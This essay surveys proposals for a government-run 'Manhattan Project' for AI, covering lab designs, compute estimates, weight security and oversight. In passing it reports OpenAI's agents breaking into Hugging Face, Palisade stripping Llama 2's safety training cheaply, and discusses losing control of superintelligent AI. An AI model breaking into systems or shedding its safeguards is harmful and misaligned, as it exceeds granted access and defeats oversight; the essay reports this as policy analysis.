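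Very little of this work would be secret. The Federation expects staff could do much of the security research without classified information. Some staff would need clearances for particular tasks, such as checking whether a model could leak specific secrets. The laboratory would also use the freedom to publish to attract researchers. According to the Federation, people with new doctorates often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers when they join AI companies, and senior researchers earn at least five times the limit. An FFRDC could pay more than a government office, but would also need to offer researchers something they could not get in industry.

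The laboratory would mostly study models that others had already trained, because training one on an industrial scale can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The Federation suggests two possible sizes. A prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, it cites the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored centre at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

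Congress has barred only the Pentagon from creating new FFRDCs, so Commerce could set one up. It would first have to show that no existing centre could meet the need. The Federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence, and that Commerce's own centre, which MITRE runs, covers only cybersecurity. Commerce signed the contract for that centre about 17 months after its first public notice. The Federation wants the new laboratory within two years, which is slow compared with the pace at which companies release models.

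### The Department of Energy's laboratories

Daniel Poneman, Deputy Secretary of Energy from 2009 to 2014, proposes using existing laboratories. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, an essay from shortly before the 2024 presidential election, he argues against simply copying the Manhattan Project, because private companies own most of the AI technology and pay for its development.

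He still thinks the institutions the Manhattan Project left behind would be useful. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories and has protected nuclear secrets for almost eighty years. It also has some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its staff know how to expand the electricity supply that AI data centres need.

Under Poneman's plan, the laboratories would help several competing companies at once, as the Idaho National Laboratory does with rival designers of nuclear reactors. There, each company gets its own team of laboratory scientists, and confidentiality agreements bar the teams from sharing what they learn. Poneman would use similar compartments to protect each American company's secrets from its competitors as well as from spies.

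Poneman also wants Congress to pass a comprehensive law on the deployment, use and export of AI, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. He argues that the internet grew without such a law and that adding security afterwards has been difficult and expensive. He does not specify in the essay which AI research, if any, the law would make secret.

Poneman ran a uranium enrichment company until 2023, so he is not a neutral judge of his recommendation to use new nuclear reactors to power AI. The government has since adopted something close to the rest of his plan. The laboratories now work with several AI companies at once, partly through the Genesis Mission, but Congress has not passed the law.

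### Government data centres for the riskiest research

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond proposed a much larger role for the state. He sorted AI research into three levels of risk. The government would build highly secure data centres with no connection to outside networks, and companies would have to do their most dangerous research there.

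| Level | Research | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Using or extending existing models | Carry on as before |
| **Orange** | Building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time | Disclose its plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private |
| **Red** | The largest training runs and other high-risk experiments | Work only in secure government data centres, under official supervision |

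A company planning a training run above the red threshold would have to move it to a government site and test the model there extensively. The threshold might be an amount of computing power, which officials would lower if training became more efficient. The rules on disclosure would cover every AI company under American jurisdiction, including those outside the project.

Hammond proposes what he calls a public-private venture, which the government would compel the leading companies to join. Officials at the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would oversee it. The companies would share safety methods, do joint research on keeping AI under control, and agree on a common plan for building and testing the most powerful models.

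Only some of the plan's sites would be top secret. At the others, university scientists could study the inner workings of large models, which few of them can otherwise do. The government would also train its own models there for work with sensitive data, partly to avoid depending entirely on companies.

Hammond's most contentious idea is that the government should spend several billion dollars building models far more powerful than companies could justify commercially, including some that might be dangerous. Researchers could then learn what such models do years before anyone sold them, and could deliberately train models to misbehave to study how they fail. He accepts that an experiment might accidentally produce a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but he would rather take that risk in a sealed facility than wait for it to happen elsewhere. Others who worry about the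 same danger want to pause the building of more powerful models, and Hammond offers his project as an alternative.

He wrote this in 2023, and many models are now more capable than GPT-4, so officials would have to redraw his orange category before using it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a central project

Advocates of a centralised project argue that either of two possible technologies would be so important to military power that the state could not leave it to private companies. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. The second is superintelligence, which would go well beyond that.

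Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument famous in June 2024 with a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had dismissed him, allegedly for leaking information, after he criticised its security in an internal memo, according to Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*. In the essay on government, Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects it to come about roughly like this:

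1. Models keep improving until leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close.
2. A frightening event makes the danger obvious. A model might hack critical systems by itself, for example, or officials might discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading companies.
3. The companies agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts in a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing providers. Congress pays for a vast expansion of chips and electricity.
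4. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, although he thinks the government might nationalise the AI companies outright. Private firms make parts for American nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. He admits that, by that standard, the arrangement he expects would leave an unprecedented amount in private hands.

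The researchers might keep a private employer, but the state would control much of their working lives. They would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and have less freedom to leave. The proposal does not explain how the law would limit their right to resign, and even the Manhattan Project allowed Joseph Rotblat to leave.

His first argument for the project is that no private company could protect its model weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, so any American lead would disappear. He also argues that companies racing one another will neglect safety, whereas a single project with a secure lead could delay a training run for several months if tests gave worrying results. He thinks regulation would be too slow when the situation was changing every week.

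He also wants a reliable chain of command. He fears that the head of a private company with a superintelligence could overthrow the government. He argues that the state could already seize control by force, but that laws, courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. Whoever ran a government project would also control a superintelligence, so his argument depends on whether those restraints would still work. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials and that Congress should be told more than it was about the atomic bomb. He leaves the rest of the oversight to others, and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it.

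Under his plan, the secrecy would eventually end. Companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He would bring allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea into the project through an arrangement modelled on Churchill and Roosevelt's secret wartime agreement on nuclear weapons. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules.

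Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "descriptive", meaning that he is predicting the project whether or not anyone likes it. But he also argues that it is the only sane option and that starting early would be better than starting late, so the essay is advocacy as well as a forecast. He expects the project to start between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just begun. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was close to the frightening event he describes, but the merger of AI companies he forecasts had not happened by early December.

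### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. It asked Congress to authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give the AI industry's supplies the highest priority rating for government orders, so that manufacturers would have to deliver them before other goods.

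These measures amount to a very large purchasing programme, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Companies would do the work under contract, much as they did for OSRD, and the recommendation does not include a secret town or a general in charge. It also does not specify who would own the models or decide how to use them. The commission is an official body, but it can only advise, and Congress has not created the programme.

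### Gladstone AI's design study

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year investigating how a government-backed superintelligence project could work in practice. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers and executives, intelligence officers, former government hackers, constitutional lawyers and data centre builders. They also took former special forces soldiers to inspect large commercial data centres, and spoke to dozens of congressional offices to learn what politicians would accept.

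Harris and Harris conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They cite some public evidence, including the case of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, but much of their other evidence comes from unnamed sources, and they redacted some passages. They interviewed many people, but they chose whom to interview, so the interviews don't show that most experts agree with them. Some interviewees had already complained about security at their own companies.

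The first security proposal is a new data centre designed to be secure from the start. Many parts of an ordinary data centre come from China, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the authors fear that a project using existing equipment would install hidden weaknesses at its most sensitive site. The new centre would need at least a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and they warned in April 2025 that construction might have to start within months.

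They would also screen staff more strictly. They say that many researchers at the American companies are Chinese nationals, and that China also puts pressure on American citizens with family or money there. A project that followed this advice would lose many of the people it needed, as it would under the citizenship rule for clearances.

Harris and Harris also want the project to take offensive action. Its intelligence staff would disrupt similar projects in rival countries, and its AI would provide what they call "denial capabilities", most details of which they have blacked out. Aschenbrenner also expects the United States to stop hostile states from using superintelligence, but Harris and Harris make this part of the project's daily work.

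They ask whether the government should nationalise the companies outright or hire them for its research. They argue that it is hard to justify spending enough on security because neither the companies nor the government yet takes the military importance of superintelligence into account. Secure buildings and supply chains take years to create, so the government would have to pay for them before it knew whether superintelligence was possible. They admit that this would be expensive and politically difficult, and that people might be unable to control the result.

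The proposed project would have an oversight system like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. It would also have a planned way to release the technology's benefits to the public without weakening national security. Some of the proposed security measures could go ahead without a national project, so they are compatible with leaving the AI companies private.

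### The Apollo alternative

The main alternative to a secret project is an open one modelled on the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in 1969. President Kennedy announced the goal publicly in 1961, and Congress debated the budget every year. NASA, a civilian agency, was legally required to share information as widely as practicable. About 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its peak, most of them for companies and universities.

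An AI programme of this kind would pursue a public goal, such as reliable methods for keeping advanced models under human control. The government would pay for computing power that universities and small companies could use, and researchers would normally publish their findings. Several of the other plans have similar features, including Hammond's sites for university scientists and the researchers at the Federation's laboratory who would publish their work. AI Forge is a much smaller programme of the same kind.

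The choice between the two models depends partly on which danger seems greatest. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone worry most about theft, and secrecy is a natural response. People who worry more about mistakes, or about abuse by the project's own leaders, have reason to prefer a programme that outsiders can inspect.

An open AI programme would be harder to protect than Apollo was. Reading about a Moon rocket did not enable the Soviet Union to build one, but anyone who copied a model's weights would have the model. The programme would therefore probably have to publish its methods selectively and keep its most capable weights secure. The same people can do both open and secret work, as staff at MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory did in the Apollo years.

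### Who would control the work?

The plans answer the five questions of control unevenly.

| Plan | Who owns the facility and results? | Who employs the scientists? | Who sets the research? | Who decides on publication? | Who decides on use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private companies under government influence** | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies, except for classified work | Government for the copies it buys, companies for the rest |
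| **National AI laboratory** | Left to the agreement with the operator; companies keep their models | The operator | Commerce sets the goals; the laboratory chooses the projects | Mostly the researchers | Commerce, for the laboratory's findings |
| **Energy Department laboratories** | Government owns most laboratories; each company keeps its own technology | Laboratory operators and companies | Each company, with laboratory advice | Companies, under confidentiality agreements | Companies, within a new law |
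| **Secure data centres** | Government owns the centres; the plan does not settle who owns the models | Mainly companies | Companies, under officials and a joint plan | Not settled; some sites are top secret | Not settled |
| **Central project, Aschenbrenner's version** | A joint venture of companies and government | Probably companies | The project, under government direction | Government | Government for military uses; companies later for civilian ones |
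| **Central project, Gladstone's version** | Nationalisation and contracts both considered | Depends on that choice | The project, with stopping rival projects as a key aim | Government | A chain of command that no one person controls |
| **Open programme on the Apollo model** | Government owns shared equipment; most results are public | Companies, universities and a civilian agency | Government, in public | Researchers, with exceptions for dangerous results | Anyone for published methods; government for restricted models |

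The proposals cover security in the most detail and publication in the least. None of the plans for a central project includes a procedure for a scientist who thinks a result is dangerous, or that officials are misusing it, and wants to tell someone outside the project. The Chicago scientists who petitioned Truman in 1945 had the same problem.

### The House amendment of June 2026

Congress came closest to considering a central project in its annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In June 2026 Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed going further than the previous year's bill, which had included a Pentagon steering group to study technologies that might lead to AGI (DefenseScoop, 2025).

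Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Among many other new duties, the officer would "assess the value" of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI or other highly advanced AI. The assessment would have to cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff, resources, defences against hackers and spies, emergency plans and effect on relations with other countries.

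The amendment would order a study but would not create or fund the project. It assumes that the Pentagon would run the project, whereas Hammond's plan is for a civilian agency. The list of topics does not include who would own the models, what would happen to the existing companies or how Congress would supervise the work, although the officer could cover them.

Another clause requires the same officer to work out how to stop the most dangerous AI systems from spreading, possibly by borrowing from the Department of Energy's rules for Restricted Data. Officials would then examine the idea of making private AI research "born secret", though the clause itself would not make it so. The Pentagon would have 180 days to report on how it was organising the initiative. Its first findings would be due up to 180 days later, so Congress might wait about a year for an answer on the central project.

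The House adopted the amendment by voice vote, in a package with more than fifty others, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The package also covered dietary supplements for soldiers and LED lighting on Navy ships, and the rules allowed 40 minutes of debate on all of it. The House Rules Committee's official summary, based on information from the sponsor, mentions tracking Chinese AI and countering hostile AI, but not a central project. Some members may not have known the clause was there, so the vote is very weak evidence that the House wants such a project.

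The same bill would also strengthen the government's influence over private companies. It would renew the Defense Production Act until 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Other amendments would have the Pentagon study how well AI data centres can resist foreign spies and write voluntary guidance for its AI contractors on the risk from their own staff.

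The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to get enough votes to start debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House bill with a draft from the Senate's armed services committee.

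The amendment does not appear to have become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were then still pressing to add stricter chip export controls to the bill. Both chambers have to agree on a single text before the President can sign it. If they do not finish before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will lapse and Harrigan would have to propose his amendment again, to a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

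## Would a secret AI project deliver what its advocates expect?

Advocates of a centralised AI project expect it to have more computing power than any company, build very capable AI sooner, keep that AI from rival states and make the work safer. No government is publicly known to have built frontier AI in a single secret project, so the evidence comes from estimates, arguments about incentives and other secret programmes.

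### How much computing power could a project gather?

Berg and Ho (2025) made the most detailed public estimate of how large such a project could be in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They imagined a project started by the American government that combines private companies' computing resources and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assumed ample money and political support, and took no position on how secret the project should be or whether it was a good idea.

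Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes. Berg and Ho estimated this number in two ways. The first starts from a budget:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, the equivalent of NASA's share of GDP at Apollo's peak, and 80 per cent of it buys chips.
2. Each dollar buys 22 billion calculations per second, the rate for Nvidia's H100 chip in 2025, and this improves by 30 per cent a year.
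3. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed.
4. Engineers double the speed by using less precise numbers.

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations

The second estimate counts the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the country at about $99 billion and projected from the trend in Nvidia's sales that about $230 billion would be added each year. That would give the country the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. It is about 500 times the largest training run known at the time and 10,000 times GPT-4's.

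A single site with that many chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of over 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho thought the government could avoid this delay, because companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and officials could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority.

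The date now looks too early, because the first estimate is based on three years of spending and no project had begun by early December 2026. A project could reach that size by the end of 2027 only by taking over chips that companies had already bought. Berg and Ho also warned that a war over Taiwan might both prompt a national project and cut off its supply of chips.

### Would public money make much difference?

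Berg and Ho's figures imply an American GDP of about $30.5 trillion in 2025. If it has since grown by about 5 per cent, it is now roughly $32 trillion. For comparison with the wartime and Apollo shares of that sum, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware. The Pentagon requested much less for fiscal year 2027, $58.5 billion for AI and for linking the services' command systems, according to *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026). That included $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI Arsenal" and for supplying frontier models through GenAI.mil.

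| Spending | Share of GDP | Amount at 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | About $128 billion |
| NASA at Apollo's peak | 0.8% | About $256 billion |
| Four technology companies, planned for 2026 | 2.3% | About $725 billion |
| Pentagon request for AI and command systems | 0.2% | $58.5 billion |

The four companies therefore planned to invest nearly three times the Apollo share and more than five times the Manhattan share. The comparison is rough, because some of their money goes to things other than AI and some is spent outside the United States. Even so, a government that matched the Manhattan Project's peak spending would add less than a fifth to what these companies already planned to spend.

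The government could make a bigger difference by combining the companies' computing resources. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring the growth in training runs forward by about a year. This is the best argument from scale for a central project, because no company can pool these resources alone.

The main difficulty is that the companies' investment depends on their sales. Dean Ball, who drafted most of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in 2026, made this point in June (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Investors pay for data centres because they expect to sell AI to the whole world, and Ball argued that nobody would build a $100 billion site to serve a hundred approved companies.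 If a secret project took the chips and kept the models to itself, the government might have to replace private investment several times larger than Apollo's budget.

The Defense Production Act might let officials commandeer the computing power. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), Dean Ball accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts officials would do it. The state needs the companies, and every bank and university that relies on their models would have a reason to object.

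### Would the project be faster?

More chips shorten only part of the work. Developers try out a method in smaller training runs before they risk a large one, and each round of tests can start only after the previous round ends. Berg and Ho suggest that this may be one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff than expected.

Security clearances would also cause delays. A Top Secret clearance in industry takes 243 days on average. If the core researchers couldn't start until they were cleared, the project would lose two-thirds of the year it might gain by pooling chips. Letting them keep working at their companies during the checks could avoid much of this loss, but it wouldn't help with researchers who failed the checks or were ineligible because of their citizenship.

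Some of those who qualified would refuse to go. Ball told AI Frontiers (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025) that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Even in wartime, Oppenheimer recruited fewer than half of the physicists he wanted for Los Alamos.

In the same article Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND study on protecting AI models, replies that a project would not have to isolate everyone. Most of a developer's staff do not need to read the full weights of its best model, so the strictest rules could apply to a small group. This would make recruitment much easier, but most of the people who knew the project's methods would live and work under weaker controls.

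How much time a project would save therefore depends on how gradually it moved people. If it left the companies' teams in place and linked their computers, it might still save most of the year. Moving them suddenly to a remote site, under ordinary clearance rules, could eliminate the saving.

### China's secret chip programme

A current programme in China to build extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines shows how a state can organise scarce experts in secret. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls have kept it from ever selling one to a customer in China. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025.

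The team included former ASML engineers, many of them born in China and recently retired. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside, he recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases. The electronics company Huawei helps to coordinate thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country. Some of its chip staff sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the week. Managers keep the teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing.

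China's recruitment drive for chip experts abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Two people told Reuters that some recruits who had become citizens of other countries received Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones, although China officially forbids dual citizenship. The United States would find it hard to be so flexible under its security clearance system.

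The machine produces the right kind of light but had made no working chips by December 2025. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a later Reuters report carried by Euronext, still described the machine as years from production, although Chinese firms had begun making a less advanced type.

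The programme has moved quickly compared with the Dutch company ASML, which needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. But the Chinese engineers were copying an existing machine, some of them had worked on the original, and they could take parts from older ASML equipment. Their biggest problem has been the precision optics, which a German firm makes for ASML, and secrecy does not help them get those. An American AI project would be trying to build something new, so China's pace is a poor guide to how fast it would go.

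The Huawei case is more useful for judging whether such secrecy rules can work. A modern state can still impose aliases, isolated teams and life on site, at least where workers have little power to object. But people who knew about the prototype talked to reporters within months of its completion. The details come from anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government commented.

### What would it take to protect the weights?

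Nevo's study for RAND set out five levels of security for AI developers, from Level 1, which stops amateurs, to Level 5, which should stop the world's best spy agencies when a theft is among their highest priorities. According to AI Frontiers, such an agency can put more than a thousand people on an operation that lasts for years. Its hackers attack the network while its recruiters approach staff and its engineers tamper with equipment before delivery.

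A project at Level 5 would need at least these defences:

- **The building.** The weights would stay in a data centre with armed guards and no outside connection. Thick walls would prevent spies from working out what the computers were doing from their electromagnetic emissions.
- **The equipment.** Staff would trace where each component came from and search the systems for hidden ways in.
- **The people.** Investigators would vet them more thoroughly than for an ordinary clearance and watch for unusual behaviour afterwards. Two people would have to approve any risky action, a rule the NSA adopted after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked its secrets.

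The best argument for government involvement is that companies have too little reason to pay for this security themselves. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, the director of the non-profit Palisade Research guessed that Level 5 security might cost a third of an AI developer's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind rivals that did not. He also cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research could take five years, and estimated that most developers were then at Level 2 or 3. He had worked on Anthropic's security, but these were personal estimates and are now almost three years old.

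But government control has not always kept secrets safe. The same talk describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into its less secure contractors first. They also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. An AI project would depend on a similar chain of suppliers and create similar records on its staff.

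Connecting the model to the internet would also expose it to the risk of theft and copying. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that attackers cannot extract the weights of a connected model. Rivals can also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, which OpenAI has suggested DeepSeek used. A project could avoid both risks by keeping its model on a closed network, but then most of the economy could not use it.

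### Can secrecy keep rivals behind?

Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop a rival from training its own model. In other fields, someone else has often made the same secret discovery within a few years, and several companies and countries are now working on very similar AI systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* notes that researchers have already used open-weight models to reproduce the kind of reasoning that Anthropic's Mythos uses to find security flaws.

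The length of a project's lead matters for safety as well as for military advantage. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on a lead long enough to allow a pause when a test gives worrying results. If rivals stayed as close behind as Toby Ord expects, there would be very little time for safety research once powerful AI was near. According to Hatz, Ord therefore argues that researchers should not put off that work until then.

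Protecting the weights is still worthwhile. A thief gets a finished model at once, while a rival who learns only the method still needs the chips and time to train one. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Palisade stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars. Strong security could therefore keep a particular model from rivals for some months, perhaps longer if they lack chips, but it is unlikely to preserve a monopoly on the knowledge.

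Protecting model weights does not require a single project, because the government could help several companies protect theirs without merging them. A single site would give spies fewer places to attack, but a merged project might employ as many people with access to secrets as the separate companies do now.

### Would one project be safer than several?

Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examined this question for the research organisation Forethought in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* They accept that a single project could reduce the pressure on Western companies to release models before they are ready in order to beat one another. Its effect on China is much less certain. If the project were faster and harder to steal from, the American lead might grow until neither side felt it had to rush. But China might speed up its own work in response, and the two countries would then race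 harder than before.

Work on technology races supports part of the advocates' case. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, so a comfortable lead would help. But spending on safety can also increase the total risk in the model, because developers who feel safer may deploy an immature system sooner. A project with a large safety budget could increase the risk in the same way.

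Hadshar and Davidson found it "very unclear" whether centralising AI development would be good or bad. They leaned towards bad because it would concentrate power, and they recommended improving whichever arrangement emerges instead of pushing for a single project. Forethought published the paper as a rough research note and had limited confidence in its conclusions.

A rival might also try to stop the project by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to dominance, because its success would threaten their survival and everyone would be in danger if its makers lost control of the AI. They propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power would hold back because it knew the others could disable its systems.

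On that view, a central project would be the obvious target, and putting most of the country's computing power on one site would make an attack more effective. Secrecy could add to the danger, because a rival that could not see the project's work might assume the worst. But the theory depends on states being willing to attack a nuclear power's data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, rejects threats of preventive war as a way to control AI and proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead.

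A secret project would also worry allies. Ball says the fear he heard most often abroad was that the Americans would switch off their models in a quarrel. He says the export controls of June 2026, imposed with about 90 minutes' notice, confirmed this fear. A secret project might include a few close allies, as the Manhattan Project included Britain, but others would depend on a technology they could not inspect.

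### Who would check the project?

The classified tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 give an early sign of how secrecy affects oversight. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it significant that an intelligence agency, the NSA, now leads the evaluation of commercial AI.

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. Its hackers are among the best in the world, as Ball himself says, and Defense One (2026) quotes an official or expert who thought it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable tools. Some civilian alternatives are weak. The cybersecurity agency CISA shares responsibility for the tests, but the Brennan Center reports that it has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the Trump administration.

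Ball nevertheless objects to the secrecy. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it could lead to the government restricting access to frontier models and the public not knowing what they can do. He fears for civil liberties under such a monopoly, whoever is president. He also thinks the government would make worse decisions, because a secret process relies on a few busy officials, while a society works out how to handle a new technology through millions of people thinking about it at once. He estimated that about 20 people were designing the new system and that 15 of them knew little about AI.

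Ball was about to join a company that profits when the public can use its models, so he had an interest in open access. But his argument does not depend on his employer, and it is hard to test because the process is secret. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, when Trump signed the order, Ball guessed that officials had classified the benchmark to hide their failure to agree on anything better than a threshold of computing power. If he was wrong, officials could not easily prove it without revealing the test.

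Secrecy may also be spreading to work that used to be public. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A central project would probably be even more secretive, since the same government would build, test and use the models and would have little reason to announce that one had failed.

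Leaving the work to the companies would not make it open either. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that for months developers keep their most advanced models inside the company, where the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see them. Elected officials are easier to hold to account than company executives, as advocates of a central project argue, but only if someone independent of the project, such as a congressional committee with its own cleared experts, can find out what it is doing.

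### RAND's advice to keep options open

Two RAND papers from 2026 recommend against strategies that depend on a single outcome. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, argue that an all-out race to AGI would itself endanger the United States. States race because they expect the winner to gain a huge and lasting advantage. A country that could withstand a rival's success would have less reason to panic or attack, much as nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made the Cold War more stable.

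Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the second paper in *Import AI 473*. In it, RAND proposes a "Freedom of Action" strategy. RAND compares seven possible strategies, from American dominance to a worldwide halt, and finds that nobody knows enough to choose between them. It wants the government to spend money now on AI safety, ways to verify international agreements, modernising the security agencies and emergency plans. The best strategy depends on five uncertainties, which are also relevant to a central project.

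| What is uncertain | What it would mean for a secret central project |
|---|---|
| How soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth the benefits | If soon, a project that could stop and build defences would be more useful than one designed to win a race |
| Whether people and advanced AI can live together stably | If they cannot, building superintelligence would be a mistake whoever did it |
| Whether states can agree to hold back | If they can, secrecy could ruin the agreement, because others could not check American compliance |
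| Whether one state can gain a decisive lead | If it cannot, the project's main prize does not exist |
| Whether controls can hold back rival programmes | If they cannot, a rival could continue while the American project paused |

The case for starting a project now is strongest if a decisive lead is possible and rivals are easy to hold back. If either assumption is wrong, the government would have spent a lot of money and lost a lot of trust for a short advantage.

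Waiting is also risky, because a secure data centre takes years to build. A government that kept its options open without building one could find itself in a crisis with no secure place to work. RAND's strategy partly addresses this by funding preparations in advance. The government could build the site, give selected experts clearances and write oversight rules before deciding whether to take over any training. But such preparations can create pressure to use them, and a rival might mistake them for the start of a project.

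### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

Much of the case for a secret project rests on a comparison with the atomic bomb. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers terms for discussing rivalry and deterrence, and shows that governments once seriously considered some proposals that now look extreme.

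Nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and military uses, could do enormous harm, and tempt states to race. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, adds that both concentrate power. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She thinks the comparison helps when it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. A central project would not remove this danger if it only moved the decision from an executive to a president.

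The Manhattan Project works less well as a guide to organising AI research. A commentary in Mint calls the bomb project and today's AI development "polar opposites", because the government started and controlled the bomb project. It adds that the wartime government understood the science it was using, while today's officials depend on companies to explain what their models can do. The commentary slightly overstates the difference in control, because the wartime government also relied on universities and companies.

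AI also differs from the bomb in who can use it. The Army kept every bomb under guard, whereas an AI developer releases a model to millions of customers, some of whom may use it to break into computers or design a biological weapon. Gibbons quotes two other analysts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a powerful and improvable tool to the public. A secret project could prevent such misuse of its models by never releasing them, but it would give up most of their economic value and could not control what other developers released.

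Governments backed up nuclear secrecy with controls on materials, which are also harder to apply to AI. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium and plutonium, and several of the studies in Hatz's review propose controlling them in a similar way. But companies already own millions of these chips for ordinary business, so an inspector who found a large data centre could not tell from the outside what it was training.

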